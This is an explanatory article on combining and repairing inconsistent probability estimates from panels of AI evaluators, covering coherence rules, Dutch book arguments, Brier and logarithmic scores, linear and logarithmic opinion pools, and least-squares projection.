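# Repairing inconsistent probabilities elicited from many AI evaluators

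## What a panel of AI evaluators reports, and how its numbers conflict

Probability aggregation means combining several estimates of an event's probability into one. Statisticians have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly with human experts in mind. Many of the estimates now come from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These estimates differ from one another and often break the rules of probability, so anyone using them has to repair them as well as combine them.

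Typically, an organisation wants to know the chances of several related events, for instance that one of its systems will have an incident this year, and that the incident will come before July. It asks a panel of evaluators. An evaluator is any source of a probability estimate, whether a person, a model, or a single run of a model. A run is one independent sample from the same model given the same question, and two runs can return different numbers because models choose their words partly at random. The organisation then has a table of estimates, but it can act on only one number per event.

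*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The model needs a probability for each of many risk factors, and AI-simulated experts supplied a set of them for comparison with human experts' estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure, in which one language model answers under several cybersecurity-expert profiles and gives a probability with a short rationale. Simulated experts are attractive because few people know both the subject and the state of AI development, as participants noted in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). In the ransomware study, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But some of the simulated experts' estimates implied that an AI able to do a harder task would help attackers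 less than an AI able to do only an easier one.

Such a table can have two separate faults, disagreement and incoherence. Evaluators disagree when they give different probabilities for the same event, such as 0.10 and 0.30 for an incident. Estimates are incoherent when the probabilities given for related events cannot all be right together. A single evaluator's estimates can be incoherent, and evaluators whose own estimates are coherent can still disagree widely.

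### Events and coherence

An event here is anything that will either happen or not, described precisely enough that people can later determine which. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines a list of events with estimated probabilities as coherent if some single probability distribution gives every event exactly its estimated probability. The definition allows the same event to appear more than once, and two different estimates of one event make the list incoherent, so disagreement is a special case of incoherence. Disagreement is still worth distinguishing from other incoherence, because averaging always removes it but may leave the rest unchanged.

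Three simple rules follow from the definition, and Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use them to test AI forecasters:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. If rain has probability 0.3, no rain has 0.7.
- If exactly one of several events must happen, their probabilities sum to 1. A home win, a draw and an away win are an example.
- An event is at least as likely as any event that implies it. A candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so the 1% margin cannot be the less likely of the two.

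Estimates can satisfy all of these rules and still be incoherent, so the rules are only quick checks, and the full test is the definition of coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 that a day will be warm, 0.6 that it will be rainy, and 0.2 that it will be both. These estimates break none of the rules, but they imply that the probability of a warm or rainy day is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is impossible because no probability exceeds 1.

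Language models often fail the quick checks. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models related questions in separate chats. For almost every combination of model and rule, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios. There were far fewer violations when the questions were asked within one conversation.

### An example panel

The numbers below are invented. Three evaluators estimate the chances of three events. A is "the system has a reportable incident this year", B is "it has one in the first half of the year", and not-A is "it has none this year".

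| | A | B | not-A | A plus not-A | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Evaluator 3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

In a coherent row, A plus not-A equals 1, and B minus A is at most 0 because an incident in the first half of the year is also an incident this year. Every evaluator breaks both rules. Evaluator 3's probabilities for B and not-A also sum to 1.02, when they can sum to at most 1 because B and not-A exclude each other.

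Either the year's first incident comes in the first half, or it comes in the second half, or the year has no incident. A set of estimates is coherent if it comes from three nonnegative weights on these cases that sum to 1. B is the weight of the first case, not-A is the weight of the third, and A is the sum of the first two. Evaluator 2 gave 0.28 for B and 0.70 for not-A, which leaves 0.02 for the second case and makes A 0.30, but the evaluator gave 0.20 for A. If the 0.20 for A and the 0.28 for B are right instead, the second case has a probability of −0.08, which is impossible. At least one of the three numbers must change, but arithmetic alone cannot show which one is wrong.

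Averaging resolves the disagreement between evaluators but not the inconsistencies. The averages equal evaluator 2's row, so they contain the same two violations. All three evaluators err in the same direction, giving A and not-A probabilities that sum to 0.90, so the averaged probabilities also sum to 0.90. If one evaluator's pair had summed to 0.90 and another's to 1.10, those two errors would have cancelled, but an organisation cannot count on that.

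### What contradictory numbers cost

Suppose an incident would cost the organisation $1 million, and a safeguard that reliably prevents one costs $250,000. The security team uses the average for A, 0.20, calculates an expected loss of $200,000 and rejects the safeguard. The insurance team uses the average for not-A, 0.70, which implies a 0.30 chance of an incident and an expected loss of $300,000, so it wants to buy. Both teams have read the table correctly. A third team, which is planning spring staffing, finds a higher risk for six months than the security team found for twelve. Yuan and colleagues point out that forecasts are valuable mostly as inputs to decisions, and that nobody can tell how to act on two directly conflicting estimates.

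An older argument uses bets to show what is wrong with inconsistent probabilities. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned it in passing in the 1920s, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. The argument treats each probability as a fair price, so someone who gives A a probability of 0.20 will buy or sell, for $0.20, a ticket that pays $1 if A happens. If someone uses the averages as prices, an opponent can buy one ticket on A for $0.20 and one on not-A for $0.70. The seller takes in $0.90 but has to pay out $1.00, because exactly one of the tickets will win, and so loses $0.10 whether or not there is an incident. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

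By de Finetti's theorem, as Andrews (2026) states it in *Revealed Rationality*, a set of estimates is open to no sure loss if and only if it is coherent. A bet with stake *b* on an event priced at *p* earns the bettor *b*(1 − *p*) if the event happens and costs *bp* if it does not. Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar of total stakes, allowing bets in either direction. For evaluators 1 and 2, and for the averages, that profit is $0.05, which the opponent gets by staking 50 cents each on A and not-A. For evaluator 3 it is $0.06, which the opponent gets by buying A at 0.30 and selling B at 0.42, with 50 cents staked on each. If B happens, so does A, and the two payouts cancel. If B does not happen, the opponent owes nothing. The opponent therefore keeps at least the difference in price in either case.

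The argument has a well-known weak point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that the loss is sure only if somebody places and settles the bets. An incoherent person can decline to bet, or may be lucky enough to meet an opponent who takes the other side of each bet and so guarantees them a gain. Nobody is likely to run a Dutch book against a panel of language models, so the theorem is more useful here as a test of coherence that needs no outcomes. This matters because some of the risks in question will never have an observable answer. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a study of language-model panels for risk estimation, gives the example of the probability that an adversary moves on from reconnaissance to an attack.

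Andrews stresses that passing the test proves little about accuracy. The row 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 is coherent, but it would be very inaccurate for a system that seldom fails.

### Odds, calibration and scores

Judging accuracy, and later combining estimates, takes a few more definitions.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.20 therefore means odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, in this case ln 0.25 = −1.39. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of 0, and probabilities equally far above and below 0.5 have log odds of equal size and opposite sign, so 0.80 has log odds of +1.39. A small change in probability changes the log odds more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the log odds by 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 raises them by only 0.04.

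A forecaster is calibrated if the events it gives probability *p* happen a fraction *p* of the time. Of 100 events given probability 0.20, about 20 should happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain fell in only half of the cases where the forecast chance was 0.80 or higher. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, made the same comparison for an open-weight AI model. They sorted its forecasts on 965 news questions into ten bins and found an average gap of 0.11 between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies.

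A score has to reward telling wet days from dry ones as well as calibration. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is calibrated but gives no information about which days will be wet. The Brier score rewards both. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.20 scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Brier's original version adds the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large. On that version, ten actual forecasts in the 1950 paper scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for a constant forecast of 0.3.

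The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The forecast of 0.20 scores −ln 0.20 = 1.61 if the event happens and −ln 0.80 = 0.22 if it does not. Lower is again better, although some papers, including Turtel and colleagues', drop the minus sign so that higher is better. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score is 4.61. The logarithmic score has no maximum, and *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes that a wrong forecast of 0 or 1 scores infinity.

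Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes 0.20 and reports it expects a score of 0.20 × 0.64 + 0.80 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 0.10 instead gives 0.20 × 0.81 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.17, which is worse by 0.01, the squared difference between belief and report. The expected Brier penalty for misreporting always equals this squared difference. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel's (2025) review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. Proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, so a method for combining estimates may look better on one than on the other.

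### Sampling noise and shared error

An evaluator's error on a question combines sampling noise, which varies from run to run, with shared error, which all the evaluators on a panel have in common, for instance because they learned from the same misleading text. Averaging reduces only the sampling noise. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 0.40 and the runs of one model scatter around 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected squared error of an average of *n* independent runs is then 0.20² + 0.10²/*n*, which is 0.050 for one run, 0.041 for ten, and always above 0.040. The organisation sees ten answers close together and may well mistake their agreement for accuracy.

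Evaluators on an AI panel usually make highly correlated errors. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that forecasters working from identical input make nearly the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.906 between two draws from one model on numerical estimation questions. A panel's effective number of evaluators is the number of independent evaluators whose average would be as precise as the panel's. At a correlation of 0.906, thirty draws have an effective number of about 1.1.

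Evaluators can be coherent and still share an error, because every run can return the same coherent but wrong row. The table also doesn't show how much of the error is shared. The nine numbers in the example panel could come from three runs of one model or from three people who have never met, but the people's average would usually deserve more trust.

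## Averaging probabilities or averaging odds: the opinion pools of 1961 to 1986

The three evaluators in the example panel put the chance of an incident this year, event A, at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. An opinion pool is a rule that combines such estimates into one probability. The two best-known rules are the linear pool, which averages the probabilities, and the logarithmic pool, which averages their log odds.

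### The two formulas

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, and possibly back to Laplace. Stone considered a group that has to make a joint decision, whose members agree on how good each result would be but not on how likely it is. If *n* evaluators give an event the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the linear pool is

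*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

where the weights *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ are nonnegative and sum to 1. With equal weights, the pool for A is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30)/3 = 0.20.

The logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no event is the probability *p* that satisfies

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ))

For A, the three log odds are −2.197, −1.386 and −0.847, and their mean is −1.477. The pooled odds are e^(−1.477) = 0.228, and the pooled probability is 0.228/1.228 = 0.186. The product of the three odds is 1/9 × 1/4 × 3/7 = 1/84, and its cube root is also 0.228, which is why many forecasters call the method the geometric mean of odds. The result is below 0.20 because log odds spread out as probabilities approach 0, so the estimate of 0.10 lowers the mean more than the estimate of 0.30 raises it.

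With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean of the evaluators' probabilities for each outcome, then divides these means by their total so that they sum to 1.

Weights let better evaluators count for more. With half the weight on evaluator 1 and a quarter on each of the others, the linear pool for A falls to 0.175 and the logarithmic pool to 0.160. Giving an evaluator more weight on the events it knows best can make a linear pool incoherent. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Meta-inductive Probability Aggregation and Optimal Scoring*, imagine two mutually exclusive outcomes and two forecasters, each with a perfect record on a different one. If each forecaster gets all the weight on its own outcome and gives that outcome a probability of 1, the pool assigns a probability of 1 to both outcomes.

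Their remedy is to give each forecaster a single weight based on its past success, averaged over all the outcomes. With *n* forecasters and losses between 0 and 1, the pool's average loss after *t* rounds exceeds that of the best forecaster by at most √(*n*/*t*). For three evaluators and 300 questions, this bound is 0.10. The method needs questions with known outcomes, and it doesn't help when the panel consists of runs from one model, because their records will be nearly the same.

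### Properties that a pool might preserve

Statisticians have tried to choose between the pools by listing properties (axioms) that a good pool should have and working out which pools have them. Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed this work in *Combining Probability Distributions* and compiled an annotated bibliography.

Both pools satisfy the least controversial axiom, which is that if all the evaluators agree on the probability of every outcome, the pool should give those probabilities too.

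Dietrich and List consider even this axiom compelling only when the evaluators have the same information, not when each has private information. Suppose several climate experts each raise their probability for an event from a low value to 0.9, each because of different evidence. The combined evidence then supports a probability above 0.9. For such cases Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. If two experts started from even odds and each now has odds of 9 to 1, their pooled odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. (Extremizing, which researchers later tested on geopolitical forecasts, is a related correction.) But two runs of one model on the same question have almost no private information, so multiplying their odds would count the same evidence twice.

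A second axiom concerns merging events. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, illustrate it with two forecasters, Rodrigo and Stefan, who disagree about how heavy any rain will be but agree that the chance of no rain is 0.5.

| | Heavy rain | Light rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodrigo | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Stefan | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Linear pool | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.515 |

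Pooling these three outcomes and then merging heavy and light rain into "rain" gives a chance of rain of 0.500 with the linear pool and 0.485 with the logarithmic pool. Merging first gives 0.500 with either pool, because both forecasters put the chance of rain at 0.5. So the order changes the result only for the logarithmic pool. Pooling all three outcomes logarithmically also raises "no rain" to 0.515, although both forecasters said 0.5. The logarithmic pool keeps the forecasters' probabilities when they agree on every outcome, but it can change the probability of a single event they agree on when they disagree about other outcomes.

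With the linear pool, the pooled probability of an event depends only on the evaluators' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List mention two practical advantages: a group can pool one event at a time, and nobody can change the pooled chance of snow by adding hail to the list of questions. They also question the axiom, because it's hard to see why the pooled chance of "snow or wind" should ignore what the evaluators think about snow and about wind separately.

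Under the third axiom, external Bayesianity, pooling and then updating on new evidence that all the evaluators share should give the same result as updating and then pooling. Suppose an audit of the organisation's system finds a fault, and everyone accepts that such a fault has probability 0.6 if an incident is coming this year and 0.2 if not. By Bayes' rule, the finding triples the odds of A. If the evaluators pool first, the linear pool goes from 0.20 to 0.429. If they update first, their estimates become 0.25, 0.429 and 0.563, and the linear pool is 0.414. The logarithmic pool is 0.407 in either order, because the finding adds ln 3 to every evaluator's log odds and therefore to the mean.

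If the organisation's rule is to shut the system down above 0.42, the order determines whether it does. Dietrich and List point out that someone could exploit this by choosing when to disclose a finding.

Elkin and Pettigrew are less sure that the order should make no difference. In their example, Daniel thinks that a horse probably won yesterday's race and Fang thinks it probably lost. They deserve equal weight until a newspaper reports that the horse won. Daniel's record is now better, so his opinion on today's race should count for more. The linear pool makes exactly this adjustment, according to a theorem that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Updating the pool gives the same result as updating each evaluator's estimate and then averaging with new weights. Each new weight is the old one multiplied by the probability that the evaluator had given to the evidence, rescaled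 so that the weights sum to 1. In the audit example, the evaluators had implicitly given probabilities of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32 to the finding, so their equal weights become 0.286, 0.333 and 0.381. With these weights, the average of the updated estimates is 0.429, the same as from pooling first. The earlier figure of 0.414 differs only because it kept the weights equal even though evaluator 3 had given the finding the highest probability.

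### Why no pool has every property

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that only linear pools satisfy both the merging and the agreement axioms when there are at least three outcomes. In outline, suppose the pooled probability of any event depends only on the evaluators' probabilities for that event. Each evaluator's probability of rain is the sum of the probabilities of heavy and light rain, and the pooled probabilities must add up in the same way, whatever numbers the evaluators gave. Among functions that stay between 0 and 1, only weighted sums do this. Preserving agreement then requires the weights to sum to 1. With just two outcomes, such as A and not-A, there is nothing to merge, and the logarithmic pool also satisfies both axioms.

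*A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) showed that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only one that satisfies the updating axiom. Without those conditions, other pools satisfy it too, and *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) described them in full. Some of them are logarithmic pools whose weights vary with the opinions in the group. Dietrich and List find the regularity conditions technical and not compelling in themselves, so they regard the case for the logarithmic pool as incomplete.

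Any pool that satisfies the agreement and merging axioms is linear. Albert Madansky showed in 1964 that a linear pool satisfies the updating axiom in every case only if one evaluator has all the weight. A group considering three or more outcomes therefore has to drop one of the axioms or give one evaluator all the weight.

Neither pool always preserves independence. Suppose one evaluator gives each of two events a probability of 0.2, another gives each of them 0.8, and both consider the events independent. Their probabilities for both events happening are then 0.04 and 0.64. The linear pool gives each event 0.5 and both together 0.34, but independence would require 0.25. The logarithmic pool of the four combinations does give 0.25, but it can fail to preserve independence when the outcomes are finer than those four. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in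 Geoscience*, agree with Genest and Zidek that it is unreasonable to require a pool to preserve independence. Dietrich and List would require it only where the independence reflects how the events are causally connected, since two events can also look independent by accident.

Statisticians still disagree about which property to give up. Evans and Guo (2022), in *Combining Evidence*, prefer the linear pool because it preserves a consensus about the evidence and other rules do not. Dietrich and List think the linear pool is defensible as a fair representation of a group's opinions, but not as a way of finding the truth. An organisation has no reason to give runs of a model the fair representation that matters on a committee. In simulations by Allard and colleagues, logarithmic pools predicted best and the linear pool worst. But those simulations combined different sources of information about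 the same place, and copies of one model do not supply that variety.

### Vetoes and high stakes

If any evaluator with positive weight gives an event a probability of 0, the logarithmic pool is 0, because it multiplies the evaluators' probabilities. If evaluator 3 had answered 0 for A instead of 0.30, the linear pool would have been 0.10 and the logarithmic pool 0. The logarithmic pool would stay at 0 even if a thousand more evaluators answered 0.30. Similarly, an answer of 1 makes the pool 1, and the pool is undefined if one evaluator answers 0 and another answers 1. Allard and colleagues see a use in geology for letting one source veto an event, because some sequences of layers are impossible and one source may show this. To avoid conflicts between answers of 0 and 1, they suggest limiting all answers to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999.

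The choice of limit then strongly affects the logarithmic pool. If the organisation raises evaluator 3's 0 to 0.01, the logarithmic pool for A is 0.061. With a limit of 0.001 it is 0.029, and with 0.0001 it is 0.014. The linear pool stays between 0.100 and 0.103. An evaluator that reports 0 only because it rounds small probabilities down would therefore make the logarithmic pool depend heavily on the limit chosen.

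Forecasters have argued about whether this sensitivity to tiny probabilities is a strength. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider gives it 0.1%. If the insider had said 0.01% instead, the linear pool would stay at about 5%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.04% to 0.33%, reflecting the insider's extra confidence.

The main objection to the logarithmic pool comes from expected value. Imagine a choice between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with an unknown probability, which two experts put at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 under the linear pool and about 5 under the logarithmic pool. Now suppose the second expert says 0.0000001% instead. Under the logarithmic pool, the gamble is then worth less than the sure gain even if the prize is 500,000, although one of the two experts still thinks there is a 10% chance of winning. Critics find this absurd.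 They reason as if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, and in that case the linear pool is exactly correct.

One reply is that calibrated experts almost never disagree by that much. If they do, either one of them knows something decisive and deserves the influence, or something has gone badly wrong. Critics answer that scientists do report probabilities like one in a trillion, because they take the figure from a model and leave out the chance that the model is wrong. Defenders of the logarithmic pool concede part of the point. They accept the linear pool for estimates that start from mutually exclusive assumptions, but keep the logarithmic pool for experts who have already weighed the alternatives. Either pool could suit a panel of simulated experts, depending on whether its prompts assign each expert a fixed set of assumptions.

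A second dispute was about whether the right pool depends on how the probability will be used. Two experts put an institution's annual chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool of 5.05% implies an expected life of about 20 years, and the logarithmic pool of 1.04% implies about 96. The experts' own probabilities imply 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505. Some concluded that one should calculate the expected life, or whatever else is needed, from each expert's probability and then average the results. Others replied that a group should settle on one probability and use it for everything.

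Most of the puzzle goes away if the estimate can change over time. Each year without a failure counts against the expert who said 10%. Under Raiffa's rule, ten such years reduce that expert's weight from 0.50 to 0.26 and the linear pool's annual risk from 5.05% to 2.7%. A group that keeps updating this way forecasts an expected life of 505 years, compared with 20 years if it holds the first year's risk fixed.

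The most awkward example for both sides uses three cards. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, and the highest card wins. The first two players each look at their own card and say that the third has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, because a player holding it would have said 0%. So the third player is certain to win, but any average of the two forecasts is 50%. Defenders of averaging call this case unusual because it requires each forecast to become more informative alongside the other. It still shows that no formula can be right for every panel if it uses only the forecasts and not what the evaluators know in common.

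### A guaranteed improvement over a random expert

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, connect the choice of pool to the choice of scoring rule. Their baseline is to pick an expert at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and report that expert's forecast. They ask which single forecast has the largest guaranteed improvement in score over this baseline, whichever outcome occurs. It is the linear pool under the Brier score and the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic score.

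Suppose two equally trusted experts give an event probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an expert picked at random has an expected score of (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53 if the event happens and (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13 if it does not. The linear pool, 0.30, scores 0.49 and 0.09, an improvement of 0.04 in each case. The logarithmic pool, 0.25, scores 0.5625 if the event happens, which is worse than the 0.53 expected from picking an expert at random.

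Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the random expert's expected score is 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it does not. The logarithmic pool scores 1.386 and 0.288, an improvement of about 0.112 in both cases. The linear pool also improves on the random expert in both cases, but by only 0.043 if the event does not happen.

The reason is how much a forecaster's score depends on the outcome. Under the Brier score, a forecast of *p* scores (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not, a difference of 1 − 2*p*. To improve on a randomly chosen expert by the same amount in both cases, a forecast's difference must equal the average of the experts' differences, so *p* must be their average probability. Under the logarithmic score, the difference is minus the log odds, so the forecast's log odds must be the average of theirs. Any other forecast does better on one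 outcome only by doing worse on the other, which lowers the guaranteed improvement.

Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice of score as a value judgement. Someone who cares about the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 has reason to use the logarithmic score and, by Neyman and Roughgarden's argument, the logarithmic pool. Each pool is the forecast with the smallest average distance from the experts' forecasts, where the score determines how distance is measured.

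The guarantee holds only relative to a randomly chosen member of the panel. Under the Brier score, the improvement equals the variance of the experts' forecasts, which is 0.04 for 0.10 and 0.50, only 0.0067 for the three estimates of A, and zero for runs that all return the same number. Neither averaging log odds nor averaging probabilities reduces an error that all the evaluators share. If every evaluator's log odds are too low by 0.5, the logarithmic pool's log odds are also too low by 0.5.

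### Complete and coherent answers

The theorems about both pools assume that each evaluator has a coherent probability for every event on the list. Elkin and Pettigrew explicitly make this assumption for most of their book. They note that the logarithmic pool cannot be applied if a group has opinions only on whether a die will land on six, on an even number, or on a number below four. The pool needs probabilities for a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and these three events are not such a set.

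The example panel violates the assumption. Applying the logarithmic pool to each event separately gives 0.186 for A, 0.264 for B and 0.707 for not-A. A and not-A then sum to 0.893, slightly further from 1 than the linear pool's 0.90, and B is still more probable than A.

Missing answers can cause the same problem even when every evaluator is coherent. Suppose one evaluator gives an incident this year a probability of 0.10 and skips the question about the first half of the year, while another gives the first half 0.20 and skips the full year. Each question has only one answer, so there is nothing to average, and the combined list makes an incident in the first half of the year twice as likely as one in the full year.

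## Repair by least-squares projection, 1974 to 2008

Projection replaces an incoherent set of estimates with the nearest coherent set, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. The example panel's averages of 0.20 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.70 for not-A become 0.26, 0.26 and 0.74.

Coherence requires that A and not-A sum to 1 and that B is at most A. Raising A and not-A by 0.05 each, to 0.25 and 0.75, would correct the sum but leave B above A. The nearest coherent set therefore gives A and B the same probability *t*, and not-A the probability 1 − *t*. The sum of squared changes is (*t* − 0.20)² + (*t* − 0.28)² + (*t* − 0.30)², where the last term is for not-A, which moves from 0.70 to 1 − *t*. The sum is smallest when *t* is the mean of 0.20, 0.28 and 0.30, which is 0.26. The security and insurance teams now both calculate an expected loss of $260,000, and both want the $250,000 safeguard.

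### De Finetti's dominance result

Agreement between the two teams would be worth little if the repaired numbers were less accurate. Bruno de Finetti showed in *Theory of Probability* (1974) that they cannot be, if accuracy means the total Brier score, the sum of the squared errors over all the events. For any incoherent set of estimates, some coherent set has a lower total whatever happens. For a coherent set, no such rival exists. The example panel has three possible outcomes:

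| Outcome | Total for the averages | Total after projection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident in the first half | 1.6484 | 1.6428 | 0.0056 |
| First incident in the second half | 1.2084 | 1.1628 | 0.0456 |
| No incident | 0.2084 | 0.2028 | 0.0056 |

Unlike the Dutch book argument, this one does not depend on betting. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) calls it a partial vindication of probability as a way of expressing chance.

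The reason is geometric. The three estimates are the coordinates of a point. Each outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that does not: (1, 1, 0) for an incident in the first half, (1, 0, 0) for a first incident in the second half and (0, 0, 1) for no incident. The coherent sets of estimates are the weighted averages of these three outcomes, and together they form a triangle. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the estimates to the outcome that occurs.

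The averages lie off the triangle. The line from them to the nearest point of the triangle makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from that point to any corner. If the angle were smaller, a short step from the nearest point toward that corner would stay inside the triangle and come closer to the averages, which is impossible. Pythagoras' theorem then implies that moving from the averages to the nearest point reduces the squared distance to each corner by at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.06² + 0.02² + 0.04² = 0.0056. The reduction is exactly 0.0056 for two outcomes because the nearest point lies on the edge between their corners, where the angle is exactly 90 degrees.

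Other coherent sets also beat the averages in every outcome. For example, the set 0.28, 0.22 and 0.72 gives reductions of 0.0032, 0.1232 and 0.0032. Projection has the largest guaranteed reduction, but it makes A and B equally likely, which leaves no chance that the year's first incident comes in the second half. No evaluator gave that forecast, and a staffing team would be wrong to plan for the autumn on that basis. The alternative set leaves a 0.06 chance of a first incident in the second half.

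The guarantee applies to the total squared error, not to the error for each event. If there is no incident, the squared error for A rises from 0.04 to 0.0676, but improvements on B and not-A offset this. Projection is therefore not guaranteed to help someone who uses only the estimate for A.

The true probabilities also lie in the triangle, so the same geometry applies to them. Suppose they are 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.60 for not-A. Projection reduces the total squared error from 0.0509 to 0.0393, although it moves not-A from 0.70 to 0.74, further from the truth. Most of the error remains because projection corrects only the part that breaks the rules of probability. If every run of a model had returned 0.20, 0.15 and 0.80, projection would have changed nothing, because that row is coherent.

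### Stated probabilities as noisy measurements

De Finetti's result does not explain why anyone should choose the nearest coherent set over other coherent sets. The statistician Leonard Savage had complained in 1954 that a person can usually remove an inconsistency in many ways, and that the theory of probability gives no guidance for choosing among them. He thought people should give up the opinions they are unsure of and keep the ones they are sure of, but he had no precise way to express this.

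*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978; published in a journal in 1979) proposed treating stated probabilities as measurements. A surveyor's measured angles and distances never quite fit together because each contains some error, so the surveyor adjusts them until they obey plane geometry, as the true values do. Similarly, the paper assumes that a person has coherent probabilities but states them with errors, and that an investigator sees only the stated numbers.

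In the internal version of their method, the investigator estimates the person's underlying probabilities. If the errors in the stated probabilities are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the investigator has no strong prior opinion about the underlying probabilities, then the best estimate is approximately the projection, which is the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest sum of squared differences from the stated ones.

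One subject estimated the chances of eventually dying from cancer, heart disease, stroke, another natural cause or an unnatural cause. The five probabilities summed to 0.83 instead of 1. Least squares, which assumes equal errors in the probabilities, adds 0.034 to each. This changes small probabilities proportionally more, and the chance of an unnatural death rose from 0.08 to 0.114. When the investigator assumed equal errors in the log odds instead, that chance rose by only about 0.01, and more of the correction went to the larger probabilities. For a panel that estimates rare and serious risks, the choice of assumption about errors could matter more than the rest of the method.

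Lindley and colleagues also let the errors differ from one estimate to the next, which makes Savage's idea precise. They asked the subject for a range around each probability, took its width as a measure of the error, and divided each squared difference by the variance. Estimates with wide ranges then move most. (Researchers later gave whole judges different weights according to how coherent they were.)

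The external version instead estimates the probability of the event itself, given what the person said, so the investigator needs to know how the person's answers relate to what happens. If a person gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A 0.3, the internal version reconciles these to 0.65 for A. Suppose the investigator starts at 0.5 and expects the person's log odds for A to average +1 when A is going to happen and −1 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The answers fit the first case much better, and the external version gives A a probability of 0.77. In an extreme case, if a forecaster always says 0.6 before rain and 0.4 before dry weather, anyone who knows this can be certain of rain on hearing 0.6.

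So the external version can correct an error even when the probabilities are coherent, including an error that every run of a model makes. But it needs a record of the model's answers and the outcomes, or an investigator willing to guess what such a record would show. Lindley and colleagues concede that these judgements may be very hard to obtain. They also acknowledge the philosophical objection that it seems odd to assume a coherent investigator if people are incoherent. They reply that without this assumption somebody would have to reconcile the investigator's numbers too, and so on without end.

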